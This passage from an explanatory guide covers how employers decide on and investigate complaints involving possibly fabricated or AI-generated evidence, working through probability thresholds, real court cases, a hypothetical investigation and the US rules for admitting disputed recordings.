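The 50% row is the preponderance standard. It suits a lawsuit over money, where wrongly awarding $10,000 hurts one side about as much as wrongly refusing it hurts the other. The 91% row corresponds to the English jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

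For dismissal, a ratio above one seems right in most cases. An employer can reopen an unproven complaint on new evidence, but it can't easily restore a career. If Keller forged the messages, dismissing Reyes would also reward Keller for the forgery. The ratio of four is only an example, and it should be lower if the misconduct is dangerous. As Ali points out, the usual accuracy score for a detector gives a false alarm and a miss equal weight, so the cutoff a vendor chooses may not suit an employer that considers one much worse.

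If the employer must be 80% sure before dismissing someone, it shouldn't dismiss anyone yet. The messages make it 73% likely that Reyes abused Keller. The flagged voicemail is between 16% and 69% likely to be fake. The chance that Keller knowingly submitted a fake is lower, because someone else could have made it and left it on her phone.

Less serious measures need less certainty. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva apply the same reasoning to military commanders who must decide whether a recording is authentic before acting on it. They propose 95% certainty for an attack in a populated area, 85% for one in an uninhabited area and 70% for a reversible response without weapons. The figures are their suggestions, but the same order makes sense for employers. If moving Reyes to another floor when he is innocent would do a quarter as much harm as leaving him there when he is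 guilty, a 20% probability of guilt is enough to justify moving him.

The formula gives a poor answer if the employer counts only its own losses. A private US employer can usually dismiss an at-will employee without owing him anything, so Reyes bears most of the loss from a wrongful finding. An employer that ignores that loss will set its threshold far too low. Lawsuits and union arbitration shift part of the loss to the employer, but only for employees who can use them.

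### The value of waiting

The employer can usually check something before choosing between dismissing Reyes and doing nothing. Suppose there is a 70% chance that he did it, missed misconduct costs 1 and a wrongful finding costs 4. Dismissing him has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, and doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1, or 0.7. If a check costs 0.1 and settles whether he did it, the employer will then make the right decision, so the total cost is 0.1.

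With these figures, the check is worth making whenever the probability is between 10% and 97.5%. An employer therefore has to be very sure to justify skipping an easy, decisive check. In *Vasquez*, looking at the accused woman's phone would have taken the managers a few minutes.

Few checks are decisive. Suppose this one gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether Reyes is guilty or innocent. If it points to guilt, the probability of guilt rises to 95% and the employer dismisses him. If it points to innocence, the probability falls to 21% and he stays. The expected cost, including the errors that remain, is 0.29, still much lower than 0.7.

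A check that is right only 60% of the time would waste the 0.1 it costs here. Even a result indicating guilt would raise the probability of guilt only to 78%, below the 80% threshold, so the employer would keep Reyes either way. Before paying for a forensic report, an employer should therefore ask whether any plausible result would change its decision.

Waiting can also expose someone to harm. Suppose the threat is serious enough that missed misconduct does 3 units of harm, 2 of them while the employer waits for the result. The table compares the options at the same 70% probability, using the decisive check and assuming that paid leave does 0.2 units of harm whether or not Reyes is guilty.

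| Option | Expected cost, ordinary complaint | Expected cost, serious threat |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss Reyes now | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Check while Reyes stays at his desk | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Check while Reyes is on paid leave | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the alleged threat is serious, dismissing Reyes immediately is better than leaving him to work beside Keller during the check, but paid leave is much better than either. For an ordinary complaint, the drawbacks of leave outweigh its benefits, and the employer should just go ahead with the check.

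All of this assumes that leave is temporary and does little harm. It does more harm if it lasts for months or if the employer announces the reason for it. Eric Eiswert, the principal in the Pikesville case, settled his defamation suit on unknown terms, but a jury has set damages for a similar mistake at another Maryland school.

### What haste has cost

Dan Engler had taught at Bethesda-Chevy Chase High School for 18 years. In February 2023, two Black students told administrators that he had said he couldn't tell them apart from other Black students. Engler denies this. According to FOX 5 DC's *Former Bethesda-Chevy Chase teacher wins $500K settlement after racism allegations*, he says he told them to follow the seating chart so he wouldn't mix anyone up, and they interrupted to say he couldn't tell them apart because they were Black.

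Two days later, while the school was still investigating, the principal, Shelton Mooney, emailed staff, parents and students about a "hate bias incident". The email didn't name Engler, but he told Fox News that people quickly worked out who it was. The email contained a partial quotation that Mooney had made up. He testified that the words expressed what student witnesses had felt, according to Parents' Coalition (2025), in *B-CC principal testifies he made up quote in email*. Several administrators vetted the email before he sent it, according to Campbell (2025), in *MoCo school board ordered to pay $518K to former B-CC High teacher*.

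In July 2025 a jury found that the county school board had defamed Engler but Mooney had not. It awarded Engler $500,000, plus $18,000 in interest. By then he had spent about a year and a half on medical leave and lost his job as a rowing coach. He told FOX 5 DC that he was still about $150,000 in debt after the award.

Engler's case was a dispute about spoken words in which nobody offered synthetic evidence, but it is relevant because the expensive mistake was an announcement. The school could have kept Engler away from the two students while it interviewed the rest of the class, with little harm to anyone. Instead, it told the whole community that the incident had happened, describing it in words that nobody had said.

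The largest example of trust in faulty digital records is the British Post Office's use of Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. Horizon reported money missing from branches when none was, and the Post Office treated its figures as proof. Most of the people it accused were sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, not as ordinary employees. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000, and the BBC says that more than 900 sub-postmasters were wrongly accused of theft.

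The Post Office Horizon Inquiry (2025) called the effect on postmasters "disastrous". Some had to repay small sums, others went to prison, and some died before receiving compensation. *No ordinary scandal* (2025) reports that at least 13 people may have killed themselves and another 59 told the inquiry they had considered it. It estimates that more than 10,000 people were affected. The BBC lists divorce, alcoholism and financial ruin among the consequences.

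By July 31, 2026, the compensation schemes had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The average was about £125,000 per claimant, though many payments were interim and the amounts varied widely.

The Post Office made the same error with Horizon's records as an employer that reads a detector's flag as a 90% chance of forgery, although nobody forged the Horizon records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 10,000 branches have a thief and that all 50 show a shortfall. If the software is right about 99% of the honest branches, it will still show a false shortfall in about 100 of them, so only a third of the shortfalls would mean theft. A hundred shortfalls also don't confirm one another if they all come from the same software.

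The Post Office had reasons to doubt its Horizon system, since sub-postmasters kept complaining about it. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the inquiry, was satisfied that staff "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Each complaint was a chance to check the system, and a check would have been a very small burden compared with what followed.

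An ordinary employer won't do harm on this scale, but it could make the same error repeatedly if it uses one detector for every complaint. A detector that consistently mistakes a certain accent or brand of phone for signs of AI would lead to a series of wrongful findings that seemed to support each other.

### What delay has cost

Lillian Carranza was a captain in the Los Angeles Police Department. In November 2018 her lawyer told her that officers were sharing a photo of a topless woman and saying it was her. She complained immediately and asked the department to tell its staff that the woman was someone else and that sharing the photo was misconduct.

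The police chief, Michel Moore, believed the photo was meant to harass and slander Carranza. He decided against a message, partly because he feared it would lead some of the department's 13,000 employees to look for the photo and might disrupt the investigation. Nobody told Carranza about his decision. On December 22 a detective told her that officers were making lewd comments about the photo and that he heard people discussing it everywhere he went. Two days later she went to an emergency room with chest symptoms and very high blood pressure, and doctors kept her overnight.

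The investigation ended in August 2019. It confirmed that the photo had circulated throughout the department, but the LAPD disciplined nobody because it couldn't identify who was responsible. A jury awarded Carranza $4 million in 2022. The California Court of Appeal upheld the award, along with $610,050 in legal fees, in *Carranza v. City of L.A.* (2025). It rejected the city's argument that she had no claim because nobody had harassed her to her face.

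No source here shows that AI made the image in *Carranza v. City of Los Angeles*, though some law firms present it as an AI case. Kelley and Asghar's *Deepfakes in the Workplace* calls the image "AI-generated", and WSHB calls it a deepfake. The opinion, available on FindLaw, doesn't mention AI. It describes a photo of another woman whose features, especially her eyes, resembled Carranza's. The Los Angeles Times' *$4-million verdict for LAPD captain over fake nude photo shared by cops* (2022) reported that someone had digitally altered the woman's face, which wouldn't necessarily have taken AI. The investigator never got the photo's metadata, because the LAPD's technical staff said she would need the device it came from.

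The LAPD didn't need a forensic examination. Chief Moore already believed that the photo was an attempt to smear Carranza, so by waiting he learned nothing new about whether she was the woman in it. The delay let more officers see the photo and think it was her. Moore reasonably feared drawing attention to it, but he could have chosen something between silence and a message to all 13,000 employees. For example, one watch commander, on her own initiative, told about 30 officers that sharing such photos was wrong.

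Engler's school lost in court because it sent a message publicizing an accusation that it hadn't finished investigating. The LAPD lost to Carranza partly because it withheld a correction that it had good reason to believe was true. An employer should be cautious about announcing that someone is guilty, but it should promptly correct a falsehood about an employee who wants it corrected.

A more recent lawsuit does involve AI, but no court has tested its claims. Collin Overend Pearson, a gay trooper with about 19 years in the Washington State Patrol, sued the state in December 2025. He alleges years of discrimination, ending in an AI-generated video that showed him and another uniformed trooper kissing while a voice made a derogatory joke. Pearson had already put the agency on notice by filing a legal claim. "Instead of stopping, the conduct escalated," his lawyer told Johnson in *An AI deepfake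 was final straw for a Washington State Trooper*. The agency declined to comment on the allegations.

Kelley and Asghar write that Pearson accuses a supervisor of making the video. In their news reports on the complaint, Johnson and KIRO 7 say only that agency "personnel" made it.

Pearson's complaint also describes harm from an investigation. In 2024 someone using a fake name and email address accused him of threatening people at a gay bar. According to KIRO 7, investigators questioned staff and customers there and found no misconduct, but Pearson says the inquiry damaged his reputation. If he is right, the investigation did him substantial harm even though it cleared him. Investigators could have reduced that harm by first checking whether the accuser was real and whether Pearson had ever worked at the bar, which his lawyer says he hadn't.

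Other employees have filed similar suits. A former detective in Whatcom County, Washington, alleges that a colleague released an explicit AI video involving her in April 2025, after years of harassment. KPUG reports that she had earlier filed a claim for $30 million and that the sheriff had opened two investigations. Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Bree Smith Friedrichs, a former Nashville television meteorologist, says her station failed to deal with anonymous sexual deepfakes of her. Schwanda Rountree, an employment lawyer quoted there, says an employer can be liable for a deepfake it didn't make, and she would look at what the employer did once it knew.

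Carranza's award was nearly eight times Engler's, but the ratio doesn't measure how much more harm missed misconduct does than a wrongful finding, because the cases arose under different laws, in different states, and involved different injuries. Large verdicts are also the ones that reach the news. An employee who quietly leaves after being falsely accused, or after reporting real misconduct that nobody acted on, may suffer just as much and never receive an award.

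### Whether these costs belong on one scale

Many people will object to comparing such harms. Reyes might lose his career and Keller might live in fear of a colleague, and no common unit measures both. The harms also fall on different people, so protecting Keller doesn't compensate Reyes. Numbers such as 4 and 1 may make a manager's prejudice look scientific, because anyone who wants Reyes gone can choose a ratio that justifies firing him.

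An employer weighs wrongful findings against missed misconduct whether or not it writes the comparison down. If it dismisses Reyes when it thinks there is a 70% chance that he did it, it is treating a wrongful finding as less than 2.3 times as bad as missed misconduct, and if it keeps him, it is treating a wrongful finding as at least 2.3 times as bad. If a manager finds the first ratio shockingly low, 70% isn't enough for dismissal. Writing the ratio down before the evidence comes in also makes it harder to adjust later to suit a favorite.

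The employer rarely needs an exact ratio either. If reasonable people put the ratio anywhere between 2 and 10, the threshold for dismissal lies between 67% and 91%. They would all keep Reyes if the chance of guilt were 50% and dismiss him if it were 95%, and would disagree only about cases in between. The case for waiting depends even less on the ratio. In the ordinary complaint, with a 70% chance of guilt, waiting for the decisive check is better than both alternatives as long as a wrongful finding is more than a third as bad as missed misconduct, and hardly anyone would put the ratio lower than that.

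This addresses the worry about false precision better than the worry about fairness. The calculation counts a hearing only as a way to reduce errors, so an employer who relied on it would skip the hearing whenever the expected saving was too small. At a 99% probability of guilt, the expected cost of dismissing Reyes is only 0.04, so a check that costs 0.1 isn't worth making. But most people would say that Reyes should still see the evidence and answer it, because he could lose his job. An employer can set a minimum procedure in advance, including notice, a copy of the file and a chance to respond, and use expected costs only to decide how much further to investigate.

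## How to run the investigation, step by step

Some parts of an investigation take weeks, but others can't wait a day because logs expire and colleagues start to talk. Acas publishes detailed guidance on organizing the work, and US employment lawyers have begun to adapt their advice to AI. No published study appears to measure whether any of these procedures reduces wrongful findings or missed misconduct. The support for each step comes from reasoning and from cases like *Vasquez*, in which an employer skipped one.

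Suppose Keller and Reyes work for a private US company with 80 employees, one personnel manager and one IT technician. On Monday, September 14, 2026, Keller brings in her screenshot and says the five messages arrived on Friday evening.

### Preserve the records first

In *HR Internal Investigations 2026*, Bertram (2026) advises US employers to have their IT department suspend automatic deletion and back up the relevant systems. Acas gives camera footage as an example of evidence with a time limit. Keller's company overwrites its door footage after seven days, so on Monday morning the technician saves Friday's footage, along with the door-badge records, the chat logs and both employees' company email.

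The personnel manager copies the screenshot directly from Keller's phone, computes its hash, and records who handed over what and when. Acas, in *Step 3*, recommends also recording why the investigator collected each item. That record will help if someone later accuses the company of searching for private information without good reason.

One person should look after the evidence throughout. HaystackID's *When Seeing Isn't Believing* puts the delay at one to three days when forensic investigators hand evidence to the separate team that prepares documents for a lawsuit. HaystackID sells such services, but an employer can name one custodian without buying them.

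The company saves its logs before it tells Reyes about the complaint. Acas' *Conducting workplace investigations* (2019) recommends telling the accused from the outset unless there is a very good reason not to, such as a risk of tampering. It gives the example of an employer who collects a home worker's laptop before explaining why. Here the delay is only a few hours, and Reyes gets a letter setting out the allegation on Monday afternoon.

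### Choose interim measures that don't presume guilt

One of the messages contains a threat, so the company has to separate the two employees before it knows who is telling the truth. Acas lists alternatives to suspension, including different shifts, another site and working from home. It warns that moving the person who complained, unless they ask to move, could look like a punishment and lead to a legal claim. In an example from the 2019 guide, two employees accuse each other after an argument, and the manager moves the one whose work will suffer less. That reasoning suits mutual accusations better than it suits Keller's complaint.

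Reyes therefore works on another floor from Tuesday, with the same pay, hours and duties. The letter says that the move is temporary and isn't a finding, and that the company will review it on September 21. He and the personnel manager agree to tell colleagues that he is working upstairs for a while.

If no other floor were available, paid suspension might be necessary. Acas treats it as a last resort, and Wedderburn warns in *Suspension out of sight out of mind* that it can be "profoundly distressing".

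Keller needs protection too. The personnel manager tells her whom to call if anyone retaliates, and asks to see any proposed change to her hours, duties or pay before it takes effect. Diamond recommends a written policy that protects good-faith complaints but allows discipline, including dismissal, for false ones. The policy should say "knowingly false", because otherwise an employee with a real threat on her phone may stay silent for fear that nobody will believe it.

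When a message contains a threat, an employer should also consider reporting it to the police. Lawrence Cameron, a former federal prosecutor, suggests this for some deepfake incidents in the podcast *Fake Footage, Real Consequences* (Diamond and Schifter, 2026). The police can obtain records that the company can't. Keller reports the messages on Tuesday, and the company continues its own inquiry.

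### Ask the accuser how she got it

Where a screenshot came from often matters more than how it looks. TechRadar's *In an era of deepfakes, can digital evidence still be trusted?* recommends finding out who captured it, when, and whether anyone can trace it to the original data.

In *Strategies for combatting the proliferation of fake evidence* (2025), the law firm Morgan Lewis suggests first asking whether the evidence seems too good to be true, whether an original source exists, and whether the backstory is complicated. The question about the source is the most useful. Real threats can be conveniently explicit, and honest people break phones and lose passwords, so a yes to either of the other questions is only a reason to check further.

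Keller's written complaint reads as if a chatbot wrote it. Foxwell notes in *Understanding Risks Of Employees' AI-Drafted Complaints* that employees increasingly draft complaints this way. That style doesn't suggest that the screenshot is fake, but a chatbot may have added or smoothed over details, so the personnel manager asks Keller to describe Friday evening in her own words.

Keller then opens the conversation while the manager watches. It contains the five messages, timestamped between 9:14 and 9:31 p.m. The number saved as "Tom Reyes" ends in 0187 and doesn't match the one in his personnel file. Keller scrolls up to a text from August 19, in which the sender claimed to be Tom with a new phone. She says she saved the number under his name that day.

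This takes ten minutes and changes the case. Reyes may have a second number, Keller may have a second phone, or someone else may have posed as Reyes.

If the screenshot had arrived anonymously, the company would have no phone to examine. It could ask the sender for the original, search its own systems, and ask Keller whether she had received such messages. It shouldn't discipline anyone on the basis of the screenshot alone. If a known witness asks for anonymity, Acas advises in *Step 5* to agree only in exceptional cases, such as a genuine fear of revenge, because the accused can't fairly question a statement from an unknown person. The investigator should also warn the witness that their name might come out in legal proceedings.

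An employer may know who made the accusation but not who forged the evidence. Mondaq's *A deep dive on deepfakes* recommends asking the target of a deepfake who might have made it. The answer is only a lead, so the employer should test it before treating the named person as a suspect.

### Show the accused the actual item

In *Step 4*, Acas recommends asking neutral questions and considering an early interview with the accused, because it shows which facts are in dispute. But its advice on witnesses is to give the accused a copy of the written evidence if the employer takes further action, which may be weeks later. That is too late for a disputed file, because the logs that could confirm the accused's answer may have expired by then.

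The personnel manager interviews Reyes on Tuesday, September 15. She first asks where he was on Friday evening, before he can fit his answer to the times on the screen. Then she gives him a copy of the whole conversation, including the number, and asks:

- whether he has ever used that number;
- whether anything in the messages is true, and who else would know it;
- what record or person could support his answer.

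Reyes says the number isn't his and that he was at his daughter's swim meet until about ten. He also points out that one message complains about payroll taking "six hours" of overtime off him in August, but the payroll system shows the correction was four hours. This is weak evidence for him, since an angry man might exaggerate, but he could not have offered it if the manager had only described the messages. She gives him until Friday to add anything else.

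After two days, the company knows that the conversation is on Keller's phone and came from a number nobody has linked to Reyes, but it doesn't know who used that number.

### Personal phones and refusals

Published advice conflicts most sharply over personal phones. Diamond, quoted by Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), recommends checking the phones of both the accuser and the alleged harasser, including deleted files. In *Conducting a disciplinary investigation*, the British law firm Chattertons advises employers to avoid gathering obviously personal material such as private emails and diary entries. Acas advises searching only in exceptional circumstances, and says the employer will usually need consent even if the contract allows a search.

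The law explains some of the difference. Advocate Magazine's *Deflategate and the California workplace* describes phones as legally distinct from other belongings because they hold so much highly personal information. US public employers must also follow the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches. *Cell Phone Searches by Employers* explains that the Supreme Court upheld one public employer's review of text messages on a device it owned, but established stronger privacy protection for phones that people own.

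A narrow request to examine a phone avoids most of the conflict. The owner can keep hold of the phone and search for one number while the investigator watches. If the case needs a full copy, an outside examiner can hold it and give the employer only the messages between agreed numbers on agreed dates. A short consent form should state what the examiner will look at, who will see the results and when the examiner will delete the copy. The employer should make the same request of both people.

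Reyes searches his phone for 0187 in front of the manager and finds nothing. He also downloads his September record from his carrier's website, and it lists no texts to Keller that evening. He refuses to allow a full copy of the phone because it contains messages about his wife's medical treatment.

Acas advises employers to ask for the reason behind a refusal and try to resolve it, not to treat the refusal as a sign of guilt. An innocent person with something embarrassing on their phone has good reason to refuse a full copy. If, hypothetically, 60% of guilty people and 40% of innocent people would refuse, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, and a refusal would raise a 50% probability of guilt to 60%. The manager records both the request and Reyes's reason.

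Wiping a company phone after being told not to is much stronger evidence, but even then an employer can lose by deciding too early. Ireland's Labour Court heard the case of Miro Krpeta, the operations manager of a small cargo inspection company. The owner had refused him leave for December 24, 2018, and on that day Krpeta's wife texted that he was ill. The company's phone bill later showed his phone roaming abroad. The owner called him to a meeting without saying why and refused to let him bring a colleague. Krpeta refused to hand over his work phone and erased it. He later told the court that he had been in Croatia on December 24.

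The owner hired an independent investigator, who upheld two of three allegations. The owner then rejected the finding on the third, ran the disciplinary hearing himself and dismissed Krpeta. The court found the dismissal unfair because the owner had made up his mind before hearing Krpeta's side, and held that an independent appeal could not make it fair. It cut the compensation by 77%, to €32,000, because of Krpeta's conduct.

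### Small employers

The Irish company paid for an independent investigator and an independent appeal, but let the accuser make the decision. A small employer that can afford only one outsider may do better to hire someone to decide the case, since a careful manager can often collect the evidence.

Acas would prefer a third person to hear any appeal, but accepts that in a small organization the decision-maker may have to do it. It suggests outside consultants only in exceptional circumstances, because of the cost. A company with no spare manager could ask another local business to lend one. Keller's company has enough people for all three roles. The personnel manager investigates, the operations director will decide, and the owner stays uninvolved so as to be able to hear any appeal.

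### Look for evidence outside the disputed item

In *Gathering evidence*, the law firm Burges Salmon advises listing the possible sources for each issue and keeping the search proportionate. The main issue is now who used the number ending in 0187.

The manager starts with the overtime. Payroll's first draft of the August correction listed six hours, and a supervisor changed it to four before it reached Reyes. Only three people saw the draft: Keller, the supervisor and another payroll clerk, Owen Pike. This makes it less likely that Reyes wrote the messages, but a colleague posing as Reyes could have sent them, or Keller could have sent them to herself. The manager interviews the supervisor and Pike separately, without telling either what the other said. Both deny knowing the number.

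Another parent confirms that Reyes was at the swim meet and remembers talking to him at about 9:20. He could still have sent a text from the bleachers, so the alibi is weaker evidence in his favor than the draft.

### Decide whether to pay for an examiner

In one article, Diamond calls a forensic analysis of all evidence essential to any harassment investigation, but in July 2026 she recommended outside experts when an investigation could end in dismissal or put the company at risk. Acas requires only a reasonable investigation. In its example, an investigator looking into false expense claims collects the forms and receipts but not the employee's phone records or browsing history. The narrower advice is better because few employers could afford to examine every file.

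Law firms' advice on spotting fakes is not enough on its own. Diamond's article lists unnatural blinking, mismatched lighting and robotic audio as signs of a deepfake, but she has since said that visual flaws are getting harder to detect. The article also cites harassment guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, but Diamond and Schifter's podcast describes that guidance as rescinded.

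The best recent US prices come from ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse* (2026), a survey of 53 people, mostly at law firms and companies that sell or buy such services. For England and Wales, the Legal Aid Agency's *Guidance on the Remuneration of Expert Witnesses in Crime Cases* (2026) lists the most it will normally pay in criminal cases, which may be less than a private client would pay. Disklabs (2024), a British laboratory, has published its prices for government customers. The ranges from Derick Downs are a vendor's figures and less reliable.

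| Work | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the data on one phone, US | Over $350 (49% of respondents) or $250–$350 (25%) | ComplexDiscovery |
| Analysis and report, US | $350–$550 an hour (55%) or less (30%) | ComplexDiscovery |
| Expert testimony, US | $350–$550 an hour (47%) or more (26%) | ComplexDiscovery |
| Standard examination of one phone, US | $1,500–$3,500 in total | Derick Downs |
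| Computer or telecoms expert, England and Wales | About £83 an hour | *Guidance on the Remuneration of Expert Witnesses in Crime Cases* |
| Voice expert, England and Wales | £107.64 an hour, or £82.80 in London | *Guidance on the Remuneration of Expert Witnesses in Crime Cases* |
| Analysis of phone company records, UK | £95 an hour | Disklabs |

Derick Downs gives a standard turnaround of 5 to 10 business days for a phone, with a premium of 25% to 50% for rush work. Another vendor's guide, Naegeli USA's *How to Authenticate and Ensure Video Evidence Integrity*, estimates a few days to several weeks for video. In a lawsuit, an expert on a disputed video can cost tens of thousands of dollars, which many people can't pay, according to Law360's *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities*. Few employees could pay even for a phone examination, so the employer should cover the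 cost and give both sides the report.

Keller's company decides that her phone is worth examining. The examination could show that the messages came from an app that fabricates conversations, which would discredit her complaint, or that they arrived over the network, which would mean someone sent them. Six hours of analysis would cost $2,100 to $3,300 at the usual US rates, plus the cost of copying the phone. Keller agrees, and the examiner copies her phone on Thursday, September 17, and returns it the same day.

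The report arrives on Monday, September 28. The messages reached the phone over the network at the times shown, and Keller created the contact on August 19. The examiner can't tell who held the other phone.

### Record the finding and how sure it is

After two weeks, the company has enough evidence to make a decision, though it hasn't solved the case. Acas tells investigators to report what happened on the balance of probabilities. A single verdict on whether the complaint is "upheld" would leave out most of what the company has learned, so on September 30 the operations director separately records how likely each explanation is.

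| Who sent the messages? | Estimate | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes, from a second number | 15% | He never saw the six-hour draft, but he had a grievance about the overtime |
| Keller, from a second phone | 20% | She saw the draft, but she volunteered her phone and no motive has emerged |
| Someone else posing as Reyes | 65% | At least two other people saw the draft |

The estimates are judgments, and another director's might differ by ten points or more. But the estimates for Reyes and Keller are both far below 80%, the example threshold for dismissal used earlier. The director also writes down what could change the estimates, above all the subscriber records for the number.

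The letter to Reyes says that the evidence doesn't show he sent the messages and that he will face no discipline. The letter to Keller says that the company accepts she received them, hasn't identified the sender, and has made no finding against her. Reyes returns to his desk on October 1. Keller has the option to move but chooses to stay.

The company keeps the report in a restricted file, not in either person's personnel record. It also asks Keller to keep the messages. In *Ramandeep Kaur v Sun Mark Ltd & Ors* (2024), a British employer asked to inspect an employee's phone and notebook again after she had won part of her case. A company that has deleted its copies of the evidence by that stage can't answer new questions about it.

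### What to tell everyone else

During the first week, a colleague asks in a group chat whether Reyes has threatened someone. Very few people need to know the details, so the personnel manager replies only that the company doesn't discuss personnel matters and that nobody should assume anything.

Telling few people about the accusation also limits the risk of a defamation claim. Dobson (2026), *$300-million claim against Workday thrown out over note on 'aggressive behaviour'*, reports that employment lawyers emphasize qualified privilege, the legal protection for honest statements to people who need to know. An email to 80 employees would be much harder to defend.

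Acas suggests warning participants that breaching confidentiality may be a disciplinary matter, though they should still be able to talk to a representative. A US employer should get legal advice before giving this warning, because federal labor law protects many employees' right to discuss their working conditions with each other.

If a disputed recording is already public, as at Pikesville High School, the employer will have to say something. It can state that it has received the recording, that it doesn't yet know whether it is genuine, and when it expects to say more. It should refer to "a recording that appears to feature the principal" rather than "the principal's remarks", which assumes the recording is genuine. It shouldn't call the recording fake either.

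### Appeals, new evidence and correcting the record

An appeal lets someone new notice what the first two people missed. Keller appeals on October 7, arguing that the personnel manager should have pressed Pike harder. The owner reads the file, has the manager interview Pike again, and upholds the finding on October 21 because still nothing connects Pike to the number. The owner's letter adds that the company will reopen the case if new evidence appears.

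On Monday, November 16, nine weeks after the complaint, the police tell Keller, and then confirm to the company in writing, that the number belonged to an internet calling service and that Pike's bank card had paid for the account. This is quick for a police inquiry. In the Pikesville case, detectives needed nine months just to get into a phone, and many police departments would give five text messages a low priority. Without the police, the sender would probably have remained unknown.

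Pike could say that someone else used his card, so the company doesn't dismiss him that afternoon. Like Reyes, he gets a letter, a copy of the evidence and a chance to answer. The company puts him on paid leave because he works beside Keller and may have threatened her. On November 20 he admits that he sent the messages.

The company then corrects its records. "Not shown to have sent the messages" was accurate in September but now understates Reyes's innocence, so the director replaces it with a finding that he didn't send them. The personnel manager tells everyone who knew about the accusation about the new finding and asks Reyes whether he wants a wider announcement. He asks for one sentence in the group chat where the rumor started. Keller gets a letter confirming that her complaint was honest and that the threat was real.

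## How courts decide whether disputed evidence is admitted

In the hypothetical case, Pike's confession kept the dispute out of court. Suppose instead that Keller's evidence is a voicemail in which a voice that sounds like Reyes's threatens her and insults her for being a woman. She has complained about several such messages, the company has done nothing, and she sues it for harassment in a US federal court. She wants to play the voicemail to the jury, but the company says the voice is a clone.

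Keller is offering the recording as Reyes's own words, so it matters whether he spoke them. But if the company had fired Reyes over the voicemail and he had sued for discrimination, the company could offer the same file just to show what its managers heard before they decided to fire him. It would then have to prove only that the managers had received this file, even if the voice was a clone.

### The rules that apply now

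Under Rule 901(a), Keller needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the voicemail is what she says it is. Rule 901(b) lists examples of sufficient evidence, including the opinion of a person who knows the speaker's voice. Keller has worked with Reyes for years, so her testimony that she recognizes his voice will usually be enough.

Rule 104 divides the work between the judge and the jury. For most questions about admission, the judge decides the underlying facts, and the party offering the evidence must show that they are more likely than not true. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair, federal judge Jesse Furman (2026), explains that this standard comes from a 1987 Supreme Court decision, *Bourjaily v. United States*, because Rule 104(a) doesn't state one. Authenticity has an easier test under Rule 104(b), and the judge decides only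 whether a jury could reasonably find the item genuine. A judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that Reyes left the voicemail should therefore still let the jury hear it, as long as reasonable jurors could find that Reyes left it.

The jury then decides whether the voicemail is real. The company can put Reyes on the stand, question Keller about her phone and call a forensic examiner. This arrangement relies on jurors to tell real recordings from synthetic ones, or at least to know when they can't. But participants in the study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, summarized on Legal Theory Blog, did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart.

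Two more rules let Keller prove some technical facts with a signed certificate instead of a live witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify a record that an electronic system produced, such as a log from the phone carrier's voicemail server. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify that a copy matches the data on a device, usually by comparing hashes. Keller has to give the company written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate before the trial.

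These certificates save money, but they don't show that Reyes spoke. If someone called Keller's number and played a cloned voice, the copy in court would still match the file on her phone. The server log would still show that a call came in at 9:14 p.m. and perhaps which number it came from.

The company could also object under Rule 403, which allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. But the rule is an unreliable way to keep out a suspected fake, even a shocking one. Deciding whom to believe is the jury's job, so many courts applying the rule assume that the jury will believe the evidence.

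Rule 403 works better against the liar's dividend. In *United States v. Peterson*, the 2019 appeal mentioned earlier, it was the basis for excluding a general demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message. The rule doesn't cover what lawyers say in argument, but judges can control that directly, as the judge in *Lee v. City of Troy* did after defense counsel baselessly called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured".

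So the company needs a reason to doubt this particular voicemail, and can't just tell jurors that nobody can trust voicemails anymore. But even if it has a good reason, under the present rules the recording still goes to the jury.

### What draft Rule 901(c) would change

The Advisory Committee has been working on AI since 2023 and has drafted an addition to Rule 901 for suspected deepfakes. In the May 2026 version, the dispute over Keller's voicemail would go as follows:

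1. The company presents evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated the voicemail, in whole or in part. If it can't, the ordinary rules apply.
2. If it succeeds, Keller has to persuade the judge that the voicemail is more likely than not authentic. If she can't, the jury never hears it.
3. If the judge admits the voicemail, the company can still try to persuade the jury that it is fake.

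Unless the court ordered otherwise, the company would also have to give Keller reasonable notice before trial so that she had time to respond. Obtaining a certificate wouldn't avoid the new test, because the draft also covers items offered under Rule 902.

| Situation | Present rules | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| The company has no evidence of fabrication | The jury hears the voicemail | The jury hears the voicemail |
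| The company has credible evidence, but the judge thinks it 60% likely that the voicemail is genuine | The jury hears it | The jury hears it |
| The company has credible evidence, and the judge thinks it 30% likely that the voicemail is genuine | The jury hears it | The judge excludes it |

The table assumes that a reasonable jury could find the voicemail genuine in all three situations. Only the last result changes, but the draft would also change what Keller has to prove. Recognizing the voice would usually no longer be enough, because someone who knows Reyes could honestly mistake a good voice clone for him. She would need support from outside the recording, such as phone company records, a backup made before the dispute, or evidence of where Reyes was that evening.

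The committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, told its May meeting that the draft would reverse the results of two recent cases. One was the New York decision that kept out videos of child abuse partly because deepfakes are becoming common. The other was a federal case in Virginia, where the court accepted a witness's testimony as enough to admit a video despite a credible claim that it was fake. The draft would therefore make some genuine recordings easier to admit and some suspicious ones harder.

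### Who can make the first showing

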